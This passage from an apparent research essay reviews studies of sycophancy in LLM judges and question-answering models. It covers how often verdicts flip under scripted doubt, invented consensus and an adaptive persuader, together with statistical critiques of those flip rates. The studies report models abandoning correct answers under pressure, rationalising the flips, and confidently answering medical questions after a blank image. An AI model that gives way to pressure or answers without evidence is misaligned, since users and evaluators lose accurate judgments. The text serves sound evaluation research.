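Naming an answer raised the follow rate in every row. With naming held constant, the timing result reversed in three of the five rows, where models gave way less often when the objection came first. Comparing the four strengths helps test this explanation. For Llama on open-ended questions, naming an answer added 49.5 points at the weakest strength and 47.5 at the next. At the two strongest, where SycEval's messages already name an answer, the extra naming made no significant difference.

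Naming an answer raises the follow rate partly because a model told only that it is wrong has to guess which of the other three options the user wants. On multiple-choice questions, naming a wrong answer did not make Qwen3-4B abandon more correct answers (2.0% without naming, 1.0% with it). Its follow rate rose because it accepted the correct answer more often when it had first been wrong. Llama did become easier to mislead, abandoning 59.2% of its correct answers with naming and 29.3% without.

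The timing comparison by Gupta and colleagues still does not fully isolate the effect of timing. In the multiple-choice version, the early message is a question about why a certain answer is right, while the later one includes "I think you are wrong". Only the later message contradicts the model, so the reversal could come from the contradiction as well as the timing. Some difference of this kind is unavoidable, because a message cannot contradict an answer the model has not yet given.

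These models were answering questions and had at most 8 billion parameters, but LLM judges face a similar problem. In *Jagged Judges*, L1 names no verdict, while L2 names one and argues for it. When the judge scores on a scale from 1 to 5, part of the gap between L1 and L2 could therefore come from telling the judge which way to move its score. A message that states the opposite verdict without an argument would separate the effect of naming a verdict from the effect of arguing for it.

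### Where does the format instruction go?

Testers often tell a model to answer briefly or with a single letter, so that a program can read the reply. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection to the original question. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B on 36 multiple-choice questions that both models had answered correctly. The move raised the share of answers abandoned after the objection by 19.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 for Qwen3-4B. A benchmark that uses only one placement could make either model look better than the other placement would.

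This result is less secure than the one about naming. The two versions of the instruction differed slightly in wording. The difference between the models remains significant after correction for the paper's six primary tests, but not after correction for all 41 of its comparisons.

The experiment with open-ended questions is better controlled because it moved one sentence without changing its wording. Llama's follow rate fell by 5.1 points, and the share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 54.7% to 42.8%. Qwen3-4B's follow rate changed by 0.7 points, and a separate test ruled out an effect larger than 4.5 points in either direction.

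The format instruction may matter partly because it affects whether the model addresses the objection at all. On multiple-choice questions, Llama's median reply was one character long when the instruction was in the objection and 284 characters long when it was in the question. Llama gave way in 80.1% of cases with the instruction in the objection, compared with 59.5% with no format instruction. Testers comparing two kinds of pressure should therefore keep the format instruction in the same place in both.

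### Can the tester read the verdict correctly?

Letting a judge reply freely avoids that problem, but then someone has to decide what the reply concludes. Lukassen and colleagues ask their LLM judges to explain their choice and end with a letter in a fixed format. For each judge, between 0% and 2% of requests produced no verdict, mostly because Haiku refused to judge role-play texts with sexual content. The researchers exclude these requests, which is harmless at such low rates. But if pressure made a judge refuse more often, excluding the refusals would hide part of the effect.

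Gupta and colleagues used a language model to grade open-ended answers and checked it against four people, who labelled 48 responses without seeing the model's grades. Ten of the responses were cut off at the length limit. On the rest, the people agreed with one another 77.6% of the time, and the model agreed with their majority 82.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.63 among the people and 0.70 between the model and the majority.

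When the grader disagreed with the majority, it almost always marked a correct answer as incorrect. It did so about equally often in every condition, so these errors should largely cancel in comparisons between conditions. The broken-off replies were more likely to distort these comparisons, because they were counted as not giving way and were more common in some conditions than in others. In the comparison of instruction positions, however, adjusting for them changed the difference between the two models only from 6.1 to 6.3 points.

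Zhao and colleagues report much less about their check of GPT-5, the observer, on 100 transcripts from L6. They give no figure for agreement, and they used only one annotator, so readers cannot tell how often two people would have read the same reply differently. The check did not cover L5, where they assume the observer is equally reliable because its task is the same.

Two features of the observer's task could introduce errors. The prompt for the WildGuard dataset includes the baseline verdict, which might influence how GPT-5 reads an ambiguous reply. On the binary scale, GPT-5 must also answer "safe" or "unsafe" even if the judge ended up undecided. On a Likert scale, the exact score matters because of the two-point rule, but the annotator labelled only whether the verdict had changed.

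Reading errors matter most when real flips are rare. If the true flip rate is *f* and the observer misreads a share *e* of replies in either direction, the measured rate is

$$f(1-e)+(1-f)e$$

With *e* at 3%, a true flip rate of 5% would be measured as 7.7%, while a true rate of 50% would still be measured as 50%. Random misreading should therefore have little effect on the high flip rates at the end of L6, but an observer that consistently leans one way could still distort them. A neutral follow-up, with the observer reading the replies, would give a floor that includes the observer's errors, the judge's own noise and any effect of the second turn.

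## Is a judge that changes its verdict a worse judge?

A flip rate above the noise floor does not show that the judge was wrong to change its verdicts. On the five labelled datasets of Zhao and colleagues, 56% to 63% of flips at L1 to L5 were corrupting, meaning they moved away from the correct label. At L6, the share was 70%.

These shares allow a rough estimate of the lost accuracy. On the binary versions of the five datasets, the repeated counterargument (L2) flipped 22% of verdicts on average, which would have lowered accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points. The claimed consensus (L4) flipped 40%, which would have lowered it by about 5 to 10 points. At L6, a single persuader flipped about half the verdicts, which would have lowered it by about 20 points. The published shares combine binary and Likert results, so the true loss on either scale could differ.

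Zhao and colleagues also make the stronger claim that when pressure changes a verdict, it is "almost always net-corrupting". They tested 60 conditions, one for each combination of five datasets, two scales and six levels, and found a significantly corrective effect in only three. These were L2 (61.2% corrective) and L3 (57.1%) on the Likert version of WildGuard, and L4 (58.0%) on the Likert version of ToxiGen. They conclude that challenges lowered accuracy in the other 57.

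That does not follow, because a condition can fail to be significantly corrective without being significantly corrupting. If 18 of 31 flips are corrupting, the share is 58%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. The pooled figures suggest that corrupting flips outnumber corrective ones in most conditions, but Zhao and colleagues do not report in how many the difference is statistically significant.

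The three exceptions are uncertain too. A corrective share of 61.2% would need about 200 flips to differ from an even split at the reported significance level (p < 0.001). The published flip rate for that condition is 3.4%, or about 31 of the 900 verdicts that nine judges gave on 100 texts. Even if each judge saw three versions of the argument, there would be only about 92 flips. The test probably counted the same text several times, for example once per turn. Repeated flips by one judge on one text are not independent, so counting them separately exaggerates the significance.

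Almost all the flips in the two WildGuard conditions also went towards "safe" (97% at L2 and 93% at L3). If judges started out too strict and became more lenient whenever anyone objected, most of their flips would be corrections even if they weighed none of the arguments.

### The base rate

On a binary scale, every flip either corrupts a right verdict or corrects a wrong one, so the share of corrupting flips depends on how many verdicts were initially right. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 items and flips half of its right verdicts and half of its wrong ones. It then makes 40 corrupting flips and 10 corrective ones. The corrupting share is 80%, the same as the judge's baseline accuracy, even though it flipped right and wrong verdicts at the same rate.

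In general, if *a* is the baseline accuracy, *f*ᵣ the share of right verdicts that flip and *f*ᵥ the share of wrong verdicts that flip,

$$\text{corrupting share}=\frac{a\,f_r}{a\,f_r+(1-a)\,f_v}$$

When *f*ᵣ and *f*ᵥ are equal, this reduces to *a*.

Dutta and Moharir report all three quantities for the run in which challenges always opposed the judge. The table applies their percentages to 100 verdicts.

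| | Right at baseline | Wrong at baseline | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Share that flipped | 45% | 54% | 48% |
| Flips | 30.6 | 17.3 | 47.9 |

Of every 100 verdicts, 47.9 flipped after the challenge. About 64% of those flips (30.6) were harmful, meaning they turned a right verdict wrong, which matches the figure Dutta and Moharir give. The other 17.3 flips turned wrong verdicts right. Together with the 37.4 verdicts that stayed right, they put accuracy at about 55%, down from 68%.

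Yet the judges gave up wrong verdicts slightly more readily than right ones. If flips had been unrelated to correctness, 68% of them would have been harmful, compared with the actual 64%. This difference is not firmly established, because people had labelled only 86 of the 100 pairs. That left 172 verdicts from the two judges that could be checked, and only about 55 of those were wrong.

Giving up wrong verdicts more readily is not enough to raise accuracy. Accuracy rises only if

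$$\frac{f_v}{f_r}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If someone challenges every verdict, a judge that is right 68% of the time gains accuracy only if it flips its wrong verdicts more than 2.1 times as readily as its right ones. These judges flipped their wrong verdicts 1.2 times as readily. At 90% accuracy, the ratio must exceed nine, so an accurate judge can be fairly good at telling sound objections from unsound ones and still lose accuracy.

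### The missing accuracy figures

Zhao and colleagues do not report the baseline accuracy of their nine judges. The only accuracy in the paper is 60%, for an imaginary judge in a worked example. Without the real figures, the same corrupting share could mean that wrong verdicts flipped more readily than right ones, or less readily. The table shows the implied flip rate of wrong verdicts divided by that of right ones, on a binary scale, for different baseline accuracies.

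| Baseline accuracy | If 60% of flips are corrupting | If 70% of flips are corrupting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 times | 0.4 times |
| 60% | 1.0 times | 0.6 times |
| 70% | 1.6 times | 1.0 times |
| 80% | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 6.0 times | 3.9 times |

If the judges started out 80% accurate, a corrupting share of 60% would mean that they abandoned their mistakes much more readily than their correct verdicts. If they started at 50%, it would mean that they abandoned their correct verdicts more readily. A low baseline accuracy is plausible because the items were chosen to be borderline, but how low can't be inferred from that choice. The rise in the corrupting share, from about 60% at levels L1–L5 to 70% at L6, is easier to interpret because the baseline verdicts are meant to be the same at every level. It suggests that the adaptive persuader made the judges less discriminating about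 which verdicts they abandoned.

Zhao and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the judges' sycophancy consistently overpowers accurate reassessment. To support that conclusion, they need separate flip rates for right and wrong verdicts, which they could calculate from the verdicts and labels they already have. The binary tasks would be the best place to start, because the formula above applies only loosely to a Likert scale, where a baseline score of 3 is on neither side.

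The base rate also affects comparisons between datasets. On ordinary texts, a judge might be right 95% of the time. If its flips were unrelated to correctness, 95% of them would be corrupting, meaning from right to wrong. A higher corrupting share on an easier dataset would therefore not show that the judge had become easier to mislead.

### Objecting to every verdict

In most of these experiments, the challenge always opposes the judge's baseline verdict. On a binary scale, this means the tester argues for the wrong answer whenever the judge was right, and for the right answer whenever it was wrong. An ideal judge would therefore keep its correct verdicts and change the others, so with a baseline accuracy of 68% it would have a retention rate of 68%. A judge with the same accuracy that retained every verdict would be keeping the 32% that were wrong.

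Real objections may be more informative than those in a test. If people object more often to wrong verdicts than to right ones, an objection is some evidence of a mistake. A tester who objects to every verdict removes that connection, but the judge can't know this. The example of a hypothetical judge with 80% accuracy shows how much this can matter. In both rows, the judge changes its verdict after half of all objections.

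| Who objects | Right verdicts challenged | Wrong verdicts challenged | Corrupting flips | Corrective flips | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tester, to every verdict | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| Users, mostly to mistakes | 8 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 82% |

The judge responds to objections the same way in both cases, but it looks disastrous in the test and becomes slightly more accurate in ordinary use. None of these studies measures how often real users object to right and wrong verdicts. In content moderation, an appeal could be only weak evidence that the verdict was wrong, because people whose posts did break the rules also have every reason to appeal.

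The persuader at L6 isn't told which verdict is correct. It is instructed to argue for the opposite verdict using whatever works, and the suggested tactics include emotional or moral reframing. Zhao and colleagues mention earlier research on debate in which more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. In a debate the judge hears both sides, so better advocacy can also help the correct one, whereas at L6 only the judge argues for its original verdict.

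### Giving way to good reasons only

The case for allowing some flips is clearest in law. Dutta and Moharir say the aim should not be to stop judges from ever revising a decision. Suttle and Lillis explain that a court needs to be persuadable because each party has a right to be heard, which means little if the judge has already decided. An older justification for this right is that a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to decide correctly. But the decision must still be the judge's own, or the party with the better advocate would win. Suttle and Lillis quote the legal philosopher Amalia Amaya, who wants judges to avoid both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness".

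A flip rate can't show whether a judge meets this standard, because a low one is compatible with stubbornness and a high one with good sense. A better test pairs changes that should alter the verdict with changes that should not. *Judge Reliability Harness* includes both kinds of edit. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn the idea into a test of construct validity, which means whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. They report two figures for each judge:

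- *S*, the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that should not matter
- *R*, the share of verdicts that change after an edit that should matter

A judge that never changes its verdict has an *S* of 100% and an *R* of 0%, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. A simple average would give both judges 50%, so Chen and colleagues insist on reporting *S* and *R* together.

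Their judges decided whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". The control edits changed only the formatting, the style or the order of clauses. Three people compared each original with its edited version without knowing which was which. The researchers kept an edit only if at least two of the three agreed that it had the intended effect.

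A judge can raise one figure and lower the other by changing how readily it calls two sentences different, so Chen and colleagues collected graded scores and chose a cut-off for each judge that kept *S* at 90% or above. The seven judges then averaged 94.5% for *S* but only 31.9% for *R*. The most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, noticed 56.1% of the changes that mattered, and Llama 4 Scout noticed 9.3%. Wider scope changed 38.3% of verdicts, greater certainty 26.2%, and deleted hedges 21.0%, the lowest rate. A judge could therefore do very well on mechanical tests and still overlook most of what it is supposed to grade. But all seven models are smaller or cheaper members of their companies' ranges, so stronger judges may notice more.

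The annotators' judgments also showed how hard it is to edit a sentence without changing its claim. The researchers used a language model to lengthen sentences while keeping their claims the same, and it added phrases such as "as is well known". The annotators decided that 67% of the first batch of 46 had changed the claim. A filter for such phrases reduced this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed so often about the longer sentences that the researchers dropped them from the results. This supports checking a paraphrase before treating it as a mechanical change.

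The same calculation works for challenges, with the share of right verdicts a judge keeps replacing *S* and the share of wrong verdicts it flips replacing *R*. For Dutta and Moharir, these are 55% and 54%, which add up to 109%. The sum is exactly 100% for any judge that flips right and wrong verdicts equally often. By this measure, whether a verdict was right had little effect on whether the two GPT-4o judges changed it.

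Even a high score on both would not prove that a judge responds to reasons, since it could move to the right verdict after a bad argument. Testers would also need to vary the argument while keeping the proposed verdict the same, for example by pointing out either a real mistake in the judge's assessment or an invented one. A judge that changes its verdict only for good reasons should do so far more often when the mistake is real.

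The judge's own explanation is a poor substitute for this test. Dutta and Moharir found that a judge's explanations before and after a flip overlapped by an average of only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they interpret as rationalisation. But a judge that had noticed a real mistake would also need a new explanation. They suggest, but have not tested, requiring judges to identify a substantive error before changing a verdict, which would at least make the stated reason easier to check.

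### Where people disagree too

Some verdicts may be easy to flip because the item has no clear answer. On the binary version of WildGuard, the consensus challenge flipped verdicts about 10 percentage points more often when the three human annotators had split two to one than when they had all agreed. The gap was almost the same on the Likert version, at 50.8% versus 40.1%. Both Likert rates are above the task's published average of 39.5%, so the rates and the average must have been calculated from slightly different data. Zhao and colleagues report a gap of roughly 10 to 15 points at every level.

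When the annotators split, the label is only a majority view, so a flip away from it counts as "corrupting" even though one of the three would have agreed with the new verdict. A developer should probably worry less about such a flip than about one on a text that all three labelled the same way. Still, the consensus challenge flipped more than a quarter of the binary verdicts on texts with unanimous labels.

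Dutta and Moharir found a similar pattern when they grouped pairs by whether their two judges had agreed at baseline. Challenges flipped 75% of verdicts on the 17 pairs where the judges had disagreed and 43% on the 83 where they had agreed.

Neither result shows how a human rater would respond to the same pressure. Disagreement between annotators shows that different people reach different verdicts, not that one person would change their mind. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human baseline, and until someone tests human raters on L1 to L6, no one can say whether LLM judges change their verdicts more easily than the people they replace.

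### Does a stable verdict rest on better evidence?

Stability could still be useful if judges defended well-founded verdicts more firmly than guesses. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model that was answering exam questions rather than grading texts. The 60 questions came from the Italian State Examination for physicians, and each had five options and a medical image, such as an X-ray or a heart trace. The model answered each question once with the real image and once with a blank white one of the same size. The researchers then used versions of L1 and L4 from *Jagged Judges*.

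| Challenge | Flips after one turn, real image | Flips after one turn, blank image |
|---|---|---|
| L1, doubt | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| L4, three specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |

The model did not stick to its answers more often when it had seen the image. Under doubt, it gave up more of them with the image, though that difference could be due to chance. Under L4, almost every answer flipped with or without the image, which left little room for a difference. A second model flipped far less often under L4 on the 38 questions it received, and its rates were also close, at 34.2% with the image and 36.8% without. Felizzi and colleagues found no sign of less stable answers without the image, but they had too few questions to show that the two conditions are equivalent.

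How often the model changed its answer depended more on the question than on whether it had the image. Over ten turns of repeated doubt, it changed its answer 6 to 7 times on questions it could answer from the text alone. It changed its answer nearly every turn on questions it got right only with the image, whether or not it had the image. There were only four questions in the second group, so the finding is tentative, but like the WildGuard result, it suggests that instability depends partly on the question.

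The model pointed out the blank image on 35 of the 60 questions but confidently answered 29 of those anyway. In the few cases where it declined to answer, it also gave way under pressure.

On the 38 text-answerable questions, 99 of the 100 answers that had changed by the tenth turn went from correct to incorrect. Felizzi and colleagues attribute this to having chosen questions the model answered correctly, which left almost no wrong answers to fix. The consensus challenge also always argued for a wrong option, and every first-turn flip under it went to that option. But they later cite the 99 flips as evidence that challenging a suspicious answer is actively harmful. The flips can't show that, because the original answers were selected for being correct, while a suspicious answer is more likely to be wrong.

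A sharper test proposed for future work would have the challenge make a false claim that the image can disprove, such as saying that the heart trace shows a feature it lacks. A model that relies on the image should reject the claim when given the real image and be less able to do so when given a blank one.

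## How can flip rates be compared across datasets and grading scales?

Almost the same challenge can produce very different flip rates in two studies. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment in which a bare "are you sure?" flipped 46% of classifications, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. In *Jagged Judges*, one such message flipped 14.0% of binary verdicts and 0.5% of Likert verdicts. Newer models may be steadier, but these figures can't show that because the tasks also differed.

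*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that the meaning of a flip rate depends on the settings that produced it. Its researchers replayed the same answer to eleven models, with and without an objection, and varied the objection, the text of the answer, how they read the verdict, and the task. They recommend publishing these settings with every flip rate, along with a matched control and separate figures for close and firm verdicts.

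Zhao and colleagues use the same judges and escalating challenges on all 14 tasks, so their flip rates are far easier to compare than rates from separate papers. But the items still differ in how firmly the judges hold their verdicts.

### Close calls and firm verdicts

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) gives a condition for a flip. A model's answer starts with some lead over the alternative, and a suggestion pushes the model towards the alternative. The answer flips if the push is at least as large as the lead.

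Suppose a challenge always has a push of 2. If five verdicts in one dataset have leads of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6, three of them flip, a rate of 60%. If the leads in another dataset are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, only one flips, a rate of 20%, although the challenge is equally strong. The researchers therefore sort items by lead into five equal groups and compare suggestions only within a group.

Most LLM judges do not show how strongly they favor an answer, but typed decision models return a probability. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, these models flipped 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. The odds of a flip roughly halved with each 0.1 increase in confidence. In the other tests, an emotional tone and an invented citation on the better answer flipped even confident verdicts.

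Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, used teachers' ratings to separate close comparisons from easy ones. Six judges chose which of two school texts was easier to understand, then chose again with the order reversed. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed for all pairs, for the quarter of pairs with the closest ratings, and for the quarter with the ratings furthest apart.

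| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22 | 28 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20 | 34 | 4 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 21 | 30 | 8 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 16 | 27 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78 | 91 | 54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 | 43 | 4 |

The two GPT models look equally consistent overall, but nano looks more consistent on close pairs and mini on distant pairs. The choice of items can therefore change both the flip rate and which judge looks more consistent.

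Consistency on close pairs is also a poor guide to how well a judge ranks texts. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. The correlation for close pairs was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few combinations. Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs mostly cancel out, while flips on distant pairs are real mistakes. Whether flips cancel out matters less for a moderation system, where every verdict has its own consequences.

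A sample of close calls can also miss part of the effect of pressure. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, effects were several times larger near a model's decision boundary, but items the model answered with certainty still accounted for about half of the total effect in the most affected models.

### Borderline items in *Jagged Judges*

Zhao and colleagues looked for borderline items differently in each dataset. They took replies that complied with adversarial prompts from WildGuard, contestable statements from ToxiGen, and prompts that do not commit the user to a political position from Paired Prompts. They sampled HH-RLHF across its levels of harm. They could not predict which MAGE passages would be difficult, so they only balanced human-written and machine-written passages.

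To see how much this selection matters, they repeated the binary WildGuard test on 100 items drawn at random from the whole dataset.

| Challenge | Borderline items | Random items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, doubt | 28.0% | 19.6% | −8.4 points |
| L2, counterargument | 17.9% | 12.6% | −5.3 |
| L3, expert | 20.3% | 12.4% | −7.9 |
| L4, consensus | 29.0% | 16.3% | −12.7 |
| L5, rotation | 28.2% | 19.6% | −8.6 |
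| L6, adaptive persuader | 69.7% | 70.3% | +0.6 |

Selecting borderline cases raised the flip rates at L1 to L5 but hardly changed the rate at L6, which here counts success by any of three persuaders. One would expect this if the adaptive persuaders can overcome many firm leads as well as narrow ones.

The challenges also ranked differently on random items than on borderline ones. The invented consensus was the most effective of the first five on borderline items, but it flipped fewer verdicts than plain doubt on random items. The main results therefore may not show a developer who moderates ordinary posts which challenge to worry about.

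The random sample also kept WildGuard's natural mix of about 20% harmful and 80% harmless replies, so part of the difference may come from the kind of reply rather than its difficulty. The comparison covers only one dataset and one scale, so there is no reason to expect that subtracting eight points from the MAGE rates, for example, would give the rates for ordinary passages.

### How precise is a rate from 100 items?

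With a flip rate *p* measured on *n* independent items, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a judge flips 50 of 100 verdicts, the 95% margin of error on its flip rate is about 10 percentage points either way. At a flip rate of 10%, the margin is about 6 points. Two rates near 50%, each from a different set of 100 items, need to differ by about 14 points before chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Flip rates on the political tasks may be less precise, because the items come from 50 pairs of prompts and the two prompts in a pair may tend to flip together.

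Averaging over nine judges gives 900 verdicts, but on only 100 texts, so the margin of error depends on how often the judges flip on the same texts. At a flip rate of 50%, the margin would be about 3 points if the judges flipped independently, about 6 if any two judges' flips had a correlation of 0.3, and 10 if all the judges flipped on the same texts.

By this standard, the 12.7-point drop at L4 on random WildGuard items is too large to be chance, even if all nine judges flipped on the same texts. The 5.3-point drop at L2 and doubt's 3.3-point lead over consensus could both be chance. Comparing two challenges on the same items is more precise than comparing two datasets, because an unusually difficult sample affects both challenges.

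The error bands that Zhao and colleagues draw around their task averages show how much the averages depend on which judges are in the panel, not on which 100 texts are in the sample.

More repetitions don't help much either. Ayyagari resampled both the prompts and the repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that four to six of every nine neighbouring pairs in a model ranking were statistically indistinguishable. The main cause was the limited number of prompts, so even a judge with no noise would have had the same problem. A larger sample of items does reduce the uncertainty. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the 95% interval for accuracy was 13 points wide with 200 items and about 4 points wide with 1,997.

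### Why binary verdicts flip more often

On average across the tasks, binary verdicts flipped more often than Likert verdicts at every level. The table shows the gap as a difference and as a ratio.

| Challenge | First turn, difference | First turn, ratio | Tenth turn, difference | Tenth turn, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13.5 points | 31 | 14.4 points | 2.2 |
| L2 | 13.6 | 3.3 | 14.0 | 2.4 |
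| L3 | 15.3 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.1 |
| L4 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| L5 | 13.2 | 2.6 | 13.4 | 1.6 |
| L6 | 20.3 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 1.2 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the gap shrinks over ten turns. As a ratio, it shrinks at every level, but in percentage points it shrinks clearly only at L4 and L6, the two strongest challenges, and stays at 13 to 14 points elsewhere. The ratio of 31 at L1 depends on a Likert rate of only 0.5%, so a few extra flips would change it greatly.

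The rule for counting flips probably creates part of the gap. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) models a pass/fail verdict as a hidden score that the judge compares with one cutoff. A tiny change in that score flips the verdict if it crosses the cutoff, while the two-point rule requires a much larger change on the Likert scale.

In this invented example, the binary cutoff is 3, the Likert score is the hidden score rounded to a whole number, and the challenge pushes every score towards the opposite side of the cutoff.

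| Hidden score | Push of 1, binary | Push of 1, Likert | Push of 2, binary | Push of 2, Likert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | stays | 1 to 2, stays | flips | 1 to 3, flips |
| 2.4 | flips | 2 to 3, stays | flips | 2 to 4, flips |
| 2.8 | flips | 3 to 4, stays | flips | 3 to 5, flips |
| 3.3 | flips | 3 to 2, stays | flips | 3 to 1, flips |
| 4.6 | stays | 5 to 4, stays | flips | 5 to 3, flips |
| Flip rate | 60% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

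The judge moves equally far on both scales, yet the weak push produces a 60-point gap in flip rates and the strong push produces none. This fits the near-convergence at L4 and L6. It cannot be the whole explanation, since a judge may assess a text differently when asked for a score than when asked for a label. The Likert challenges in *Jagged Judges* can also name a target score, and a more distant target requires a larger change.

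Zhao and colleagues could use their existing scores to estimate how much the rule contributes to the gap. They could publish two more flip rates beside the two-point rate, one counting every change of score and the other counting only changes that cross the midpoint. If the binary rate fell between these two new rates, the rule might account for most of the gap.

A binary verdict also hides any movement that doesn't cross the cutoff, so a lower flip rate on the Likert scale is not a reason to prefer binary tests as more sensitive. In four of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the typical typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict on 19% to 24% of prompts. Cole recommends at least three grades for a similar reason.

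Converting a graded scale to a binary one afterwards can change how judges rank. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) ranked judges by how often they matched a reference label on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, then ranked them again after changing each 0.5 to 0 or 1, whichever was correct. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.03. GPT-5.4 gave 0.5 in 28.2% of its verdicts and gained 11.9 points, because the conversion counted every undecided verdict as right. The low correlation is therefore partly a product of the conversion, but it shows how much an apparently minor scoring rule can change a ranking. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats the scale as something testers should choose and control, and found that judges agreed most with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

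### Which way the verdicts move

Zhao and colleagues call the more cautious verdict restrictive and the other permissive. They report that at all six levels, binary flips go more often towards the restrictive verdict and Likert flips more often towards the permissive one. The table gives the share of flips towards the restrictive verdict, averaged over the levels.

| Task | Restrictive verdict | Binary | Likert |
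|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Unsafe | 49.1% | 23.2% |
| AEGIS | Unsafe | 58.8% | 36.6% |
| HH-RLHF | Unsafe | 61.3% | 21.9% |
| ToxiGen | Toxic | 50.0% | 28.2% |
| Political hedging | More hedging | 87.5% | 27.8% |
| Political refusal | More refusing | 85.6% | 69.1% |
| MAGE | Machine-written | 62.1% | 40.0% |

The binary half of the claim depends heavily on the political tasks. Without them, the average restrictive share is about even (48% to 50%) at L1, L4 and L6, and 57% to 70% at the other three levels. The Likert half holds on six of the seven tasks. For hedging, Zhao and colleagues concede that a direct answer could count as the restrictive one. Reversing that label would lower the average restrictive share over all seven tasks from 65% to 54% on the binary scale and raise it from 35% to 42% on the Likert scale.

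Their tentative explanation is that a Likert score can drift towards the permissive end in small steps, while a binary verdict has to change all at once. But a score can also drift towards the restrictive end in small steps, so this does not explain why the drift is permissive.

A judge's baseline verdicts might explain why its flips lean in different directions on different grading scales. On a binary scale, a "safe" verdict can flip only to "unsafe". If a judge starts with 80 safe and 20 unsafe verdicts and flips a quarter of each, it makes 20 restrictive flips and 5 permissive ones. That is 80% restrictive, even though the judge has no preference for caution. If the same judge gives mostly high scores on a Likert scale, its flips will lean the other way. Calculating separate flip rates for the verdicts that started on each side of the scale would show whether the judge still has a preference.

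### The 14 tasks side by side

The next table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped on each task in *Jagged Judges*, averaged over the nine judges. Each cell lists the binary rate, then the Likert rate. The L1 to L5 rates are based on verdicts after ten turns, and the L6 rates again count success by any persuader.

| Task | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 28.0 / 11.9 | 17.9 / 3.4 | 20.3 / 3.9 | 29.0 / 39.5 | 28.2 / 21.1 | 69.7 / 76.4 |
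| AEGIS | 33.4 / 13.6 | 20.7 / 2.2 | 21.2 / 4.6 | 30.7 / 48.2 | 31.9 / 25.3 | 78.6 / 72.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 19.4 / 11.6 | 13.9 / 3.1 | 16.6 / 6.7 | 44.0 / 39.1 | 24.6 / 16.1 | 73.8 / 81.8 |
| ToxiGen | 18.8 / 10.2 | 14.4 / 11.7 | 16.7 / 10.0 | 25.1 / 19.3 | 22.1 / 15.9 | 68.6 / 62.4 |
| Political hedging | 11.9 / 12.9 | 30.1 / 11.3 | 39.1 / 16.1 | 54.0 / 31.6 | 48.4 / 30.6 | 64.0 / 71.9 |
| Political refusal | 26.9 / 27.3 | 36.0 / 22.6 | 40.7 / 29.4 | 69.2 / 50.2 | 56.1 / 38.1 | 67.7 / 64.8 |
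| MAGE | 41.2 / 44.7 | 44.3 / 34.6 | 41.4 / 46.6 | 70.7 / 66.3 | 63.8 / 58.3 | 77.4 / 91.2 |

MAGE, the authorship dataset, has the highest flip rate in every comparison except L6 on the binary scale, where AEGIS's is 1.2 points higher. Zhao and colleagues did not filter MAGE for difficulty, so the selection of borderline items can't explain its high flip rate. They suggest that verdicts are less stable there because style is the only evidence judges have.

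Other positions in the ranking depend on the challenge. Binary hedging has the lowest rate of the seven binary tasks at L1, the third highest from L2 to L5, and the lowest again at L6. It would therefore look like the most stable task in a test that used only doubt, but one of the least stable in a test that used only arguments. The scale effect also has exceptions, since at L4 Likert verdicts flipped more often than binary ones on both WildGuard and AEGIS.

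According to the abstract, every model flipped 25% to 71% of its verdicts under scripted challenges. The table also shows that these figures are the lowest and highest binary rates at L4, 25.1% for ToxiGen and 70.7% for MAGE. Like the abstract's range for L6, this is therefore a range across tasks, not judges. It also leaves out the weaker challenges, where task averages go down to 2.2%. Individual judges vary much more. Averaged over all six levels, Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped 4% of its verdicts on the Likert version of hedging, and GPT-5 flipped 97% on the Likert version of MAGE.

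### Does a judge have a fingerprint?

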